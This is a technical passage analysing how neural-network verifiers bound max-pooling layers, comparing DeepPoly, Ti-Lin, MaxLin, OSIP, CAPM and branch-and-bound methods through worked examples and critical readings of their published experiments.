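The upper plane depends on the interval for $x_1-x_2$, and a verifier can find this interval in two ways. It can subtract the input intervals, or it can back-substitute the difference to the network input. In the toy network, where $z_1=a+b$ and $z_2=a-b$, subtracting intervals puts $z_1-z_2$ in $[-4,4]$, and the upper plane is

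$$z_2+\tfrac12(z_1-z_2+4)=2+\tfrac12(z_1+z_2)=a+2.$$

Back-substitution gives $z_1-z_2=2b$, which lies in $[-2,2]$. The plane is then

$$z_2+\tfrac12(z_1-z_2+2)=1+\tfrac12(z_1+z_2)=a+1.$$

This is the exact upper side over the diamond of reachable pairs, and the verifier obtains it without ever describing the diamond.

If the difference between the two inputs lies in $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, the upper plane exceeds the maximum by at most $-lu/(u-l)$, which it reaches where the inputs are equal. This bound depends only on the range of the difference. Suppose two inputs each range over $[0,10]$ but never differ by more than 1. The upper plane from the ReLU form is then at most 0.5 too high, whereas every plane that is sound on the whole box $[0,10]^2$ is at least 10 at the midpoint, where the maximum is 5.

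In this way, the verifier can also detect that one input dominates another even when their intervals overlap. For the inputs $a+2$ and $a+1$ from the section on simplifying the window, the difference is always 1, so the ReLU is stable and the bound is exact.

A ReLU layer between the convolution and the pooling can eliminate this gain. In an extreme case, two neurons in a window compute the same value $z\in[-1,1]$, and each passes through its own ReLU before the pooling. The outputs are always equal, but to bound their difference from above, back-substitution uses the upper line $\frac12z+\frac12$ for one and the lower line $0$ or $z$ for the other. Either lower line gives a bound of 1, which is no better than subtracting the intervals.

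Pooling before applying the ReLU fixes this and leaves the network's output unchanged. Back-substitution then gives $z-z=0$, so the verifier finds that the comparison is stable. The new order also reduces the number of ReLUs for a non-overlapping 2×2 window from seven to four, because only one is needed after the three comparisons, instead of four before them.

### What nesting costs

With more than two inputs, the verifier relaxes a maximum whose inputs already carry relaxation error. To see the effect, take the example window without $x_4$, treat the inputs as independent, and combine $x_1\in[0,5]$ with $x_2\in[1,3]$ first. Their difference lies in $[-3,4]$, so

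$$m=\max(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;\tfrac17(4x_1+3x_2+12).$$

This plane has the centre value 4, which is the best possible. Next comes $p=m+\max(0,\,x_3-m)$. Since $m\in[1,5]$ and $x_3\in[0,2]$, the difference $x_3-m$ lies in $[-5,1]$, and

$$p\;\le\;m+\tfrac16(x_3-m+5)=\tfrac16(5m+x_3+5)\;\le\;\tfrac{10}{21}x_1+\tfrac5{14}x_2+\tfrac16x_3+\tfrac{95}{42}.$$

The final plane's slack includes five sixths of the first chord's slack plus the second chord's own. The plane's minimum over the box is $\frac{55}{21}\approx2.62$, so by the test from the section on upper bounds, the threshold bound with $t=\frac{55}{21}$ lies on or below the plane everywhere. The two planes differ by $\frac16(x_2-1+x_3)$, which is one third at the centre and at most two thirds.

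The order of the comparisons matters, as does the information that the verifier keeps about the intermediate maxima.

| Upper plane | Centre value | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ti-Lin ($t=2$) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| MaxLin ($t=3$) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, then $x_1$ | 4.21 | 2.36 | 6.07 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, then $x_3$ | 4.33 | 2.62 | 6.05 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ first, then $x_2$ | 4.57 | 2.96 | 6.18 |
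| Tree with all four inputs, exact intervals for $m_1$ and $m_2$ | 4.38 | 2.67 | 6.08 |
| The same tree, back-substitution only | 4.85 | 3.24 | 6.46 |

The last row gives the result when a program rewrites the network and runs an unmodified DeepPoly on it. DeepPoly then sees $m_1$ as $x_2$ plus the output of a ReLU. Adding their intervals gives an upper bound of $3+4=7$, and back-substitution gives 5.86, although $m_1$ cannot exceed 5. The program should therefore compute the interval of each intermediate maximum from the bounds of the original inputs and store it.

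For larger windows the loss depends strongly on the arrangement. Suppose that $n=2^k$ independent inputs all have the interval $[0,1]$, and that the verifier stores $[0,1]$ for every intermediate maximum. Each level of the tree averages two planes and adds $\frac12$, so the final upper plane is

$$\frac1n\sum_ix_i+\frac k2.$$

With 64 inputs, this plane is at least 3 everywhere, although the maximum is at most 1. A chain gives a better bound, whose value at the centre is $\frac32-2^{1-n}$, which is below 1.5 for every $n$. But the constant 1 is a sound upper bound for any $n$ and needs no ReLUs.

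For independent inputs, a well-chosen direct plane is therefore always at least as tight as the rewritten one. The rewriting improves the upper bound only where correlation between the inputs narrows the ranges of their differences enough to outweigh the looseness added by nesting. A verifier could choose between the two forms for each pooling window by back-substituting the differences and using the rewritten form where the resulting ranges are much narrower than those from subtracting the input intervals.

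### Verifiers that take this route

*OSIP* (Hashemi, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) is an incomplete verifier whose main novelty is how it chooses the lower lines of ReLUs. DeepPoly picks each slope separately to minimise the area of that neuron's relaxation. OSIP chooses the slopes of a whole layer together to make the lower bounds in the next layer as large as possible, and solves a second optimisation problem for the upper bounds. Because this is hard for large layers, OSIP optimises only for the neurons in the next layer with the loosest bounds.

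According to Xiao and colleagues, OSIP verifies pooling by turning it into a sequence of affine and ReLU layers. The slope of a comparison's ReLU is a pooling weight, and optimising that slope adapts the lower plane to the next layer.

Hashemi and colleagues built OSIP on the complete verifier Venus and reported tighter bounds than leading methods on ReLU networks from the first verification competition. They also applied it to VGG16, which has more than 300,000 neurons, and proved robustness against larger perturbations than earlier tools could. These results reflect both the optimised slopes and the pooling treatment.

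Ti-Lin's comparison points the other way. Xiao and colleagues report that Ti-Lin was up to 65.0% tighter than OSIP and up to 420.9 times faster. They attribute OSIP's long running times to the extra layers, which is plausible because the work of back-substitution grows quickly with depth. But both figures are best cases, and OSIP's framework is not among the four into which they built Ti-Lin. The tools also differ in their ReLU slopes and their code, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the difference comes from pooling. A cleaner experiment would compare both pooling treatments in the same verifier.

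*CAPM* extends a method that Wong and Kolter developed for ReLU networks. It replaces each non-linear operation by linear inequalities and considers the dual of the resulting linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a sound bound, and the verifier computes one by passing coefficients backwards through the network, much as in back-substitution. For pooling it uses the chain, starting from 0:

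$$y_1=\max(x_1,0),\qquad y_2=\max(x_2,y_1),\qquad\dots,\qquad y_n=\max(x_n,y_{n-1}).$$

Starting from 0 is valid because *CAPM* assumes that a ReLU layer precedes the pooling, so no input is negative.

The method computes the interval of each running maximum from the inputs' lower and upper bounds, which avoids the loss in the last row of the table. But it computes the interval of each difference $x_i-y_{i-1}$ by interval subtraction, because a separate backward pass for every comparison would take a lot of computation. It therefore loses the rewriting's advantage for correlated inputs and still has the nesting loss. On the three remaining inputs of the example window, taken in order, its upper plane is the one with centre value 4.33.

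*CAPM* nevertheless does well in its own experiments. The table shows the share of correctly classified MNIST digits that have a robustness proof, with the average time per image in brackets.

| Network and training | $\varepsilon$ | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | 0.03 | 65% (1.1 s) | 40% (9.5 s) | 79% (230 s) |
| Small, adversarial | 0.04 | 84% (2.0 s) | 53% (8.2 s) | 85% (150 s) |
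| Medium, standard | 0.01 | 93% (4.7 s) | 95% (10.7 s) | 96% (15.4 s) |
| Large, standard | 0.01 | 73% (338 s) | 86% (1,493 s) | 86% (5,560 s) |

On these digit networks, CAPM never proved more images robust than PRIMA, but it was several times faster. On the large network, it proved fewer robust than DeepPoly too. Accumulated slack could explain this, although the experiment does not isolate the effect of the pooling bound.

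The results for CIFAR-10 colour images are quite different. On a small network with $\varepsilon=0.0024$, CAPM proved 87.5% of images robust, compared with 26% for PRIMA and 25% for DeepPoly. Given the same input intervals, some threshold bound is at least as tight as CAPM's upper plane, so this lead must come from weaker pooling planes in the other tools or from other parts of the analysis. The experiments do not include MaxLin or Ti-Lin, so they do not show whether the rewriting can beat a well-chosen direct plane.

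The comparison with α,β-CROWN should carry less weight because it covers only that verifier's initial bounds. On three other digit networks, CAPM proved 66% to 97% of images robust, and α,β-CROWN proved 0% to 37%. If α,β-CROWN started branch and bound on an image, the experimenters counted that image as unproved, because that step needed more than 13 GB of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image.

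A program can also do the rewriting while it loads a network, so that the verifier receives only affine and ReLU layers. Tools that support only these layers can then handle networks with max-pooling, and a complete ReLU verifier remains complete. To give good bounds, the conversion should move the pooling before the ReLU layer and pass on the intervals of the intermediate maxima. Dropping dominated inputs is harder at this stage because the program has no intervals until the verifier has analysed the earlier layers.

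### Why no ReLU network gives exact bounds

Replacing the tree or the chain with another ReLU network cannot remove the looseness. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the triangle relaxation is not precise for any ReLU network that computes a maximum, even of two inputs. They call an analysis precise if it returns exactly the smallest and largest output for every input box. The triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU by its chord and both lower lines, and is the tightest relaxation that treats the ReLU as a function of its own input alone.

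The proof begins with an arbitrary finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many linear pieces. Somewhere on the line $x_1=x_2$ there is therefore a small box in which each ReLU either is stable or switches exactly on that line. Within the box, every unstable ReLU depends only on the difference $d=x_1-x_2$, and a sum of such ReLUs simplifies to

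$$\gamma d+\alpha\max(0,d).$$

Baader and colleagues show that this replacement never makes the analysis looser. Repeating it layer by layer reduces the network to a linear function plus a single term $\alpha\max(0,d)$. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is $x_2+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$. If we rescale the small box to $[0,1]^2$, the analysis gives this function an upper bound of 1.5 at $(1,1)$ instead of 1, as in the table for two inputs. The original network's analysis was no tighter, so it was also imprecise.

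The difficulty arises only for functions of two or more variables. Baader and colleagues prove that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be written as a ReLU network for which the triangle relaxation is precise, and the same holds for DeepPoly's bounds. The theorem about the maximum also covers only networks that compute it exactly. An earlier result that they cite shows that, for any permitted error, every continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network for which even interval analysis is precise to within that error.

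The theorem matters little in practice for pooling, because a verifier that treats pooling as a single operation gets the exact range $[L,u_{(1)}]$ from the input intervals. The theorem shows that this range cannot be recovered from the relaxed ReLUs alone, which is another reason to store the intervals when rewriting.

Relaxations that look at more than one quantity at a time can avoid the problem. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derive the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU as a function of all the variables that enter it, when these lie in a box. For $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ on $[0,1]^2$, the upper side is $\min(x_1,\,1-x_2)$. Adding $x_2$ gives

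$$\max(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;\min(x_1+x_2,\;1),$$

which is the convex hull of the maximum. Baader and colleagues count this kind of relaxation among the multi-neuron ones, because it considers several inputs jointly.

A joint relaxation of two neurons achieves the same result. If one ReLU computes $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and another carries $x_2$ forward, their inputs determine $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the joint hull over the reachable pairs contains the same information as the hull over the box. PRIMA's inequalities for two neurons include bounds on the sum of their inputs, here $(x_1-x_2)+x_2=x_1$, and therefore describe the reachable pairs exactly. A verifier that groups only unstable neurons would not pair these two, since the ReLU that carries $x_2$ is stable.

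Baader and colleagues prove that a single layer with a joint relaxation of all its ReLUs is precise for every piecewise linear function of one variable, convex or not, but they give no corresponding theorem for functions of several variables.

Exact hulls for pairs also don't combine into an exact hull for a larger window. In the example, taking the exact hull of $m=\max(x_1,x_2)$ and then that of $\max(m,x_3)$, treating $m$ and $x_3$ as independent, gives the correct range, $[1,5]$. But at the point $(1.5,\,1.8,\,1)$, the first hull allows $m=3$ and the second then allows $p=3.5$, while the hull of the whole window allows at most $p=3.3$.

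## Carrying the bounds through a network and comparing the results

The value of a pooling plane lies in the bound it produces at the network's output. In the MaxLin paper, Xiao and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small network. It has two inputs, $a\in[-1,1]$ and $b\in[0,2]$, three ReLUs, two pooling windows that share a neuron, and two scores:

$$\begin{aligned}z_1&=a+b,\quad z_2=a-b,\quad z_3=2a-2b,\quad h_i=\max(0,z_i),\\ p_1&=\max(h_1,h_2),\quad p_2=\max(h_2,h_3),\quad y_1=p_1+p_2,\quad y_2=p_2-p_1.\end{aligned}$$

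The true class has the score $y_1$, so the verifier wants a low upper bound on $y_2$.

### One back-substitution, layer by layer

The inputs of the ReLUs lie in $[-1,3]$, $[-3,1]$ and $[-6,2]$. DeepPoly's rule for the ReLUs and MaxLin's rule for the windows give these planes:

| Neuron | Lower plane | Upper plane |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $z_1$ | $0.75z_1+0.75$ |
| $h_2$ | $0$ | $0.25z_2+0.75$ |
| $h_3$ | $0$ | $0.25z_3+1.5$ |
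| $p_1$ | $h_1$ | $0.5h_1+1.5$ |
| $p_2$ | $h_3$ | $0.5h_3+1$ |

The upper plane for $p_1$ uses the interval $[-1,3]$ for $h_1$. A ReLU output is never negative, but DeepPoly takes the interval's lower end from the lower plane $z_1$, which can be as low as $-1$.

The verifier starts from $y_2=p_2-p_1$. Since $p_2$ has a positive coefficient, an upper bound on $y_2$ needs the upper plane of $p_2$. The coefficient of $p_1$ is negative, so the verifier must use the lower plane there:

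$$y_2\;\le\;(0.5h_3+1)-h_1.$$

In the ReLU layer, $h_3$ now has a positive coefficient and $h_1$ a negative one, so the verifier takes the upper line of $h_3$ and the lower line of $h_1$:

$$y_2\;\le\;0.5(0.25z_3+1.5)+1-z_1\;=\;0.125z_3-z_1+1.75.$$

The first affine layer is exact, so the verifier substitutes its definition whatever the signs:

$$y_2\;\le\;0.125(2a-2b)-(a+b)+1.75\;=\;1.75-0.75a-1.25b\;\le\;2.5.$$

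The lower bound on $y_2$ uses the lower plane of $p_2$ and the upper plane of $p_1$. Its minimum is $-3$, at $a=-1$, $b=0$. The same procedure puts $y_1$ in $[-1,4.5]$.

The published figure gives $-0.75$ as the lower end of $h_1$, although the lower plane gives $-1$, and it uses $h_2$ as the lower plane of $p_2$, although $h_3$ has the larger midpoint. Neither slip affects the final bounds beyond rounding. However, the figure rounds the lower end of $y_2$ in the wrong direction, to $-2.99$, but the network reaches $-3$ at $a=1$, $b=2$.

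The true maximum of $y_2$ is 1, and part of the gap between it and the bound of 2.5 comes from the pooling. Because $h_3=2h_2$, the second window always outputs $h_3$, and substituting that for the plane would lower the bound to 2. The rest of the gap comes from the ReLUs. With the lower line $0.25z_1$ for $h_1$ instead of $z_1$, the bound would be 1.75 even with the original pooling planes. DeepPoly's area rule, which selects $z_1$, does not account for the later layers. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* notes that locally optimal relaxations may not give the tightest final bound.

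Xiao and colleagues conclude that their method cannot certify this perturbation, since $y_2$ may reach 2.5 while $y_1$ may fall to $-1$. But $y_1-y_2=2p_1$, which is never negative, so the second score can tie with the first but never exceed it. Back-substitution on the difference gives only $2p_1\ge2z_1\ge-2$. A verifier that also uses $h_1\ge0$ gets the exact lower bound of 0, which passes their test because it allows ties.

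### Tightness of a ReLU and its pooling together

Pooling usually follows an activation, so a plane that is best for the pooling alone may not be best for the two together. Xiao and colleagues call a pair of planes block-wise tightest if they enclose the smallest volume after the verifier has substituted the activation's bounds. They measure this volume over the box of the activation's inputs. They prove that MaxLin's upper plane has this property after a ReLU relaxed by its chord, and they use this result to explain why MaxLin beats Ti-Lin.

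A short calculation shows that the two rules still tie if the verifier stores the correct interval for each ReLU output. Let $z_i\in[l_i,u_i]$ be the ReLU's input and $r_i$ its position in that interval. If the ReLU is unstable, its output lies in $[0,u_i]$ and its chord equals $u_ir_i$, so the chord has the same position in the output interval as $z_i$ has in the input interval. If the ReLU is active throughout, both intervals and both positions are the same. Substitution into a threshold bound therefore gives

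$$t+\sum_{u_i>t}(u_i-t)\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ now refers to the ReLU's input and averages $\frac12$ over the box. This is the formula for pooling without a ReLU, so every $t$ from $\max(L,u_{(3)})$ to $u_{(2)}$ again gives the average $\frac12(u_{(1)}+u_{(2)})$. No plane over the ReLU inputs can do better, by the same argument from two opposite corners, applied to $\max(0,z_1,\dots,z_n)$. Ti-Lin's and MaxLin's upper planes are both block-wise tightest.

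The tie breaks when the verifier carries a negative lower end past the ReLU, as in the toy network. Suppose the stored interval is $[l_i,u_i]$ with $l_i<0$. The chord still averages $u_i/2$, but its average position in the longer interval is

$$\rho_i=\frac{u_i/2-l_i}{u_i-l_i}>\frac12.$$

Raising the threshold from $s$ to $t$ within the tied range changes the plane's average height by $(t-s)(1-\rho_i-\rho_j)$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the inputs with the two largest upper ends. If either has a negative lower end, this change is negative. Above $u_{(2)}$ only one input has a term, and since $\rho_i<1$, the average height increases with $t$. MaxLin's choice, $t=u_{(2)}$, is therefore the only best threshold.

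Suppose the three remaining inputs of the example window are outputs of ReLUs whose inputs lie in $[-3,5]$, $[1,3]$ and $[-4,2]$. DeepPoly's rule then stores $[-3,5]$ for the first output. With that interval, Ti-Lin's upper plane averages 4.56 and MaxLin's averages 4.38. If the verifier stores $[0,5]$ instead, both average 4. Cutting the interval off at 0 never loosens a threshold bound at any ReLU output that can occur, so a verifier should do this whichever rule it uses.

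The published proof of the theorem does not establish this. It considers an upper plane $V(h)=s\cdot h+c$ over ReLU outputs $h$ and evaluates it at the average of the chords, $u/2$. This gives

$$V(u/2)=\tfrac12V(u)+\tfrac12c,$$

but the proof writes $V(u/2)=\frac12V(u)$ and so drops half the constant term. What remains shows only that MaxLin's plane has the lowest possible value at the upper corner. DeepPoly's constant has the same value there, so by this proof it would be block-wise tightest too, although in the example it averages 5. The theorem's conclusion is correct, but it does not give MaxLin an advantage over Ti-Lin when the intervals start at 0.

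The difference formula also covers other activations. A sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Its upper line lies on or above the curve at both ends of the interval, so the line's average over the interval is at least the midpoint of the output interval. The average is higher than the midpoint unless the line is the chord joining the two ends of the curve. This favours MaxLin even when the stored intervals are exact.

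Xiao and colleagues also measured the enclosed volumes for 2×2 windows with random input bounds between $-10$ and 10. MaxLin had the smallest average volume after a ReLU, after a ReLU with a random lower slope, and after a sigmoid. The sigmoid result fits the calculation. For the ReLU, MaxLin can have a strictly smaller volume than Ti-Lin only if there are intervals with negative lower ends, so the test presumably used them, as the toy network does.

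### MaxLin's experiments

The main experiments change only the pooling planes and keep the verifier and the activation bounds the same, which is the right design for this comparison. Xiao and colleagues built MaxLin and Ti-Lin into CNN-Cert's code and averaged the certified radius over ten randomly chosen images per network. These are the radii for $p=\infty$ on some of the networks:

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | MaxLin's gain over Ti-Lin |
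|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.01318 | 0.01837 | 0.02083 | 13% |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 | 49% |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 0.00847 | 0.01221 | 0.01666 | 36% |
| LeNet with ReLU | 0.01204 | 0.01864 | 0.02093 | 12% |
| LeNet with sigmoid | 0.01684 | 0.02042 | 0.02567 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 | 16% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 | 4% |

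MaxLin had the largest radius on every network and for all three perturbation norms tested. The run times were similar. On the five-layer MNIST network, CNN-Cert took 8.4 minutes per image and MaxLin took 7.8.

The paper's headline gain of 110.6% is over CNN-Cert on the five-layer network. Relative gains like this are a poor measure of how much robustness the verifier has proved. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in steps of $1/255$, or about 0.0039. The radii for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are less than half a step, so the certified region contains no other image that such a file could store. On MNIST the gain is more substantial, from 3.3 steps to 6.9.

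A second set of experiments used the first ten test images and ERAN, the verification framework that contains DeepPoly. The competing methods were DeepPoly's original constant and 3DCertify. The average time per image is in brackets.

| Network | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Conv MaxPool | 0.00280 (0.54 min) | 0.00325 (1.21 min) | 0.00454 (0.58 min) |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.00664 (5.40 min) | 0.00763 (13.13 min) | 0.00795 (5.51 min) |
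| LeNet with sigmoid | 0.01212 (0.15 min) | 0.01472 (1.01 min) | 0.01451 (0.20 min) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00122 (11.82 min) | 0.00154 (17.75 min) | 0.00158 (12.44 min) |

3DCertify did 1.4% better than MaxLin on the LeNet with sigmoid, but MaxLin took a fifth of the time. Xiao and colleagues attribute 3DCertify's better result to differences in the networks' weights. Another likely reason is that 3DCertify can choose a different kind of plane for each window. MaxLin's largest gain over 3DCertify was 39.9%, on the Conv MaxPool network. On the other nine networks where MaxLin led, the gain was between 1.0% and 6.1%.

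On the five-layer MNIST network, MaxLin certified 0.02712 in one set of experiments and 0.00795 in the other. The test images and the surrounding verifier code both differ, so we can't tell which caused the gap. But the gap is a factor of 3.4, much larger than between any two pooling rules in either table, so ten images seem too few to support exact percentages. Xiao and colleagues defend the sample size by pointing out that, in the CNN-Cert paper, averages over ten images were close to averages over a thousand. All the rules in a table are also tested on the same images, so differences between images matter less to the comparison.

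The point-cloud experiments used 100 objects and PointNets with 16 to 256 points. With 64 points and $\varepsilon=0.005$, DeepPoly proved 32.6% of the cases, Ti-Lin 36.0%, 3DCertify 40.7% and MaxLin 47.7%. With 128 points, Ti-Lin fell to 2.3%, below DeepPoly's 4.5%, while MaxLin proved 14.8%. Ti-Lin can do worse than DeepPoly because its plane can exceed DeepPoly's constant, whereas MaxLin's plane never does.

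### Ti-Lin's experiments

Xiao and colleagues first posted Ti-Lin as a preprint in November 2022, before MaxLin, and published a much extended version in 2025. The new experiments measure certified accuracy, the share of correctly classified test inputs that a verifier proves robust at a fixed $\varepsilon$. They also give an upper limit on certified accuracy, the share of correctly classified test inputs for which an attack finds no harmful perturbation.

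These are some of their results with DeepPoly as the surrounding verifier, with average run times per case in brackets:

| Network | Cases | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Conv MaxPool | 81 | 39.5% (0.9 s) | 50.6% (2.6 s) | 53.1% (1.4 s) | 93.8% |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 99 | 90.9% (13.5 s) | 90.9% (23.2 s) | 92.9% (13.8 s) | 100% |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 99 | 38.4% (30.1 s) | 70.7% (76.8 s) | 77.8% (41.7 s) | 99.0% |
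| CIFAR-10 Conv MaxPool | 48 | 0% (19.7 s) | 0% (30.3 s) | 2.1% (17.8 s) | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 29 | 13.8% (115.1 s) | 34.5% (107.7 s) | 37.9% (95.6 s) | 72.7% |
| PointNet, 64 points | 64 | 28.1% (32.1 s) | 28.1% (81.2 s) | 29.7% (30.8 s) | – |

The percentages make the differences look larger than the counts do. Ti-Lin's lead over 3DCertify on the MNIST Conv MaxPool network is two images, and the 2.1% on its CIFAR-10 counterpart is a single image. When the percentages for all thirteen image networks are converted to counts, DeepPoly proved 438 of 805 cases, 3DCertify 506 and Ti-Lin 528. Both 3DCertify and Ti-Lin improve greatly on DeepPoly's constant bound, but Ti-Lin is only slightly more precise than 3DCertify, and its main advantage over it is speed.

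The number of images on which the attack fails is an upper limit on how many can be proved robust. On the CIFAR-10 Conv MaxPool network, the attack fails on nearly all images, but no method can prove more than one of them robust. Choosing a different pooling plane evidently can't close this gap within a single pass.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison in ERAN with joint constraints on several ReLUs. With Ti-Lin's pooling planes, adding these constraints raised the number of proved cases by only seven over the single pass, again across all thirteen networks, whereas replacing DeepPoly's constant with Ti-Lin's planes in the single pass had raised it by 90. The joint constraints also took far longer. On the eight-layer MNIST network, the average time rose from 42 seconds to 6.1 minutes, and certified accuracy stayed at 77.8%. With its own pooling planes, which come from 3DCertify, ERAN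 took 7.4 minutes on that network and certified 70.7%.

The same experiment included MN-BaB, a complete verifier that combines multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound. Its certified accuracy equals that of plain DeepPoly on twelve of the thirteen networks and is slightly lower on the last. MN-BaB's branching was probably ineffective in this set-up, perhaps because its pooling bound was too loose. These figures therefore don't show how well a complete verifier can do on pooling networks. It is also unclear what the stated time limit of 180 seconds for all experiments applied to. It can't have covered the whole analysis of an image, because some average times exceed ten minutes.

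The Ti-Lin and MaxLin papers report conflicting results for PointNet. In the MaxLin paper, 3DCertify proved 40.7% of the cases with 64 points and Ti-Lin proved 36.0%. In the Ti-Lin paper, Ti-Lin is ahead by one object. Both papers use ModelNet40 objects and the same $\varepsilon$ for this network, but their test sets have different sizes, and a difference of a few objects is enough to change which method is ahead.

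The Ti-Lin paper also tests rewriting pooling with ReLUs. OSIP's code is not public, so Xiao and colleagues rewrote the networks themselves and ran them in ERAN and α,β-CROWN. The figures they report against OSIP therefore compare two ways of handling pooling within the same verifier and do not measure OSIP itself.

On the MNIST Conv MaxPool network with $\varepsilon=0.008$, α,β-CROWN proved 56.8% of the images robust with the rewriting, in 495 seconds on average, and 65.4% with Ti-Lin, in 66 seconds. In ERAN, the rewriting proved 7.4% and Ti-Lin 45.7%. The rewriting does much worse without branching, which is consistent with the slack that nested ReLUs add. With branching, it seems to beat the pooling bound built into α,β-CROWN, which proved 45.7% at the slightly smaller $\varepsilon=2/255$.

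### Why the ranking can reverse under branch and bound

Xiao and colleagues built both fixed rules into α,β-CROWN to compare them when the verifier can split ReLUs, and allowed up to an hour of branching. Average run times are in brackets.

| Network | α,β-CROWN's own pooling bound | MaxLin | Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Conv MaxPool | 45.7% (1.7 min) | 60.5% (1.8 min) | 66.7% (1.4 min) |
| MNIST ConvNet MaxPool | 4.2% (0.7 min) | 10.4% (0.5 min) | 19.8% (0.3 min) |
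| MNIST, 5 layers | 9.1% (6.2 min) | 68.7% (3.2 min) | 85.9% (2.1 min) |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 0% (11.8 min) | 0% (10.5 min) | 0% (8.1 min) |
| CIFAR-10 Conv MaxPool | 2.1% (55.1 min) | 2.1% (50.2 min) | 6.3% (11.9 min) |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 7.1% (8.3 min) | 57.1% (6.6 min) | 85.7% (5.9 min) |

Ti-Lin now matches or beats MaxLin on every network, whereas MaxLin won every comparison in CNN-Cert. Xiao and colleagues explain that MaxLin is best when the ReLU relaxation introduces error, and that Ti-Lin is best once branching has removed that error, because Ti-Lin is neuron-wise tightest. Their explanation for MaxLin is right when the intervals have negative lower ends. Neuron-wise tightness can't fully explain Ti-Lin's results, because MaxLin is neuron-wise tightest too, so the two would tie with exact ReLUs and up-to-date intervals.

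The missing element is probably the intervals. Splitting a ReLU fixes it as active or inactive. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) proves that fixing a ReLU as inactive has the same effect on its linear relaxation as setting the upper end of its input interval to 0. For an active ReLU, the lower end becomes 0. But the verifier does not usually recompute the intervals of later neurons after each split. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing implementations keep the intervals from the start of the search because updating them for every case would take too long.

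If the pooling windows keep their old intervals, a split lowers the average position of a ReLU output within its interval. By the earlier difference formula, this favours Ti-Lin, whose plane is lower where the inputs are low. The next table shows this for the example window, with the first ReLU input in $[-3,5]$. It gives each upper plane's average over the original box, for the two intervals the verifier may have stored for the ReLU's output.

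| First ReLU | $[-3,5]$: Ti-Lin | $[-3,5]$: MaxLin | $[0,5]$: Ti-Lin | $[0,5]$: MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed by its chord | 4.56 | 4.38 | 4 | 4 |
| Split, active | 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Split, inactive | 3.63 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 3 |

With the wider interval, MaxLin leads before the split. After the split, the two tie in one case and Ti-Lin leads in the other. With the interval $[0,5]$, they tie before the split and Ti-Lin leads in both cases after it. The original box is the relevant region because α,β-CROWN represents a split by a constraint with a tuned multiplier and still bounds the resulting expression over the original input region. The average over that region is only a guide because the final bound depends on the worst point.

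Xiao and colleagues tracked the lower bound on one score difference over ten rounds of branching on the MNIST ConvNet MaxPool network. MaxLin's bound was higher at the start, but Ti-Lin's became higher as branching progressed. This agrees with the certified accuracies, though it covers only one property on one network.

Xiao and colleagues also propose Hybrid-Lin, which uses MaxLin if any ReLU that feeds the window is relaxed by its chord, and Ti-Lin otherwise. They found that its output bounds without branching were consistently tighter than MaxLin's, but they give no certified accuracies for it. The difference formula suggests a more direct rule. The verifier takes the two inputs with the largest upper ends, evaluates their upper expressions at the centre of the network's input region, and adds the resulting positions. The sum favours MaxLin if it is above 1 and Ti-Lin if it is below 1.

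Newer verifiers may reduce Ti-Lin's advantage. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou and colleagues, uses the constraints from each split to shrink the input region, then re-evaluates stored linear expressions over the smaller region to update the intervals. In one example, this update takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. The method reduced the number of cases by up to 96%, and it is part of the version of α,β-CROWN that won VNN-COMP 2025. If it also updates the pooling intervals, the two fixed rules should come closer to a tie again, but Zhou and colleagues do not compare pooling bounds.

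### How far to trust the comparison

The branch-and-bound table should be read with particular caution. With its own pooling bound, α,β-CROWN proved 9.1% of the images on the five-layer MNIST network, where plain DeepPoly had proved 90.9%. With Ti-Lin, the share proved on the seven-layer network fell from 90.1% to 0%, and nearly all of the images timed out. Xiao and colleagues warn that they had converted these networks to another file format, which preserved their accuracy but affected their robustness, so only figures within the same table are comparable. But a faithfully converted network computes the same function, so its robustness should be unchanged apart from rounding. Something may therefore have gone wrong in the conversion or in how the verifier handled the converted networks.

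Some of the figures are also inconsistent with each other. For the five-layer network, Ti-Lin has a certified accuracy of 85.9% and a timeout rate of 26.3%, which add up to more than 100%. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, the certified accuracies are 63.6% for α,β-CROWN, 74.1% for MaxLin and 90.9% for Ti-Lin. MaxLin's figure is 20 out of the stated 27 images, but no whole number out of 27 gives the figure for α,β-CROWN or Ti-Lin. Both of those fit a test set of 22 images. In that case, Ti-Lin and MaxLin each proved 20 images, and Ti-Lin's apparent lead might come entirely from the smaller denominator.

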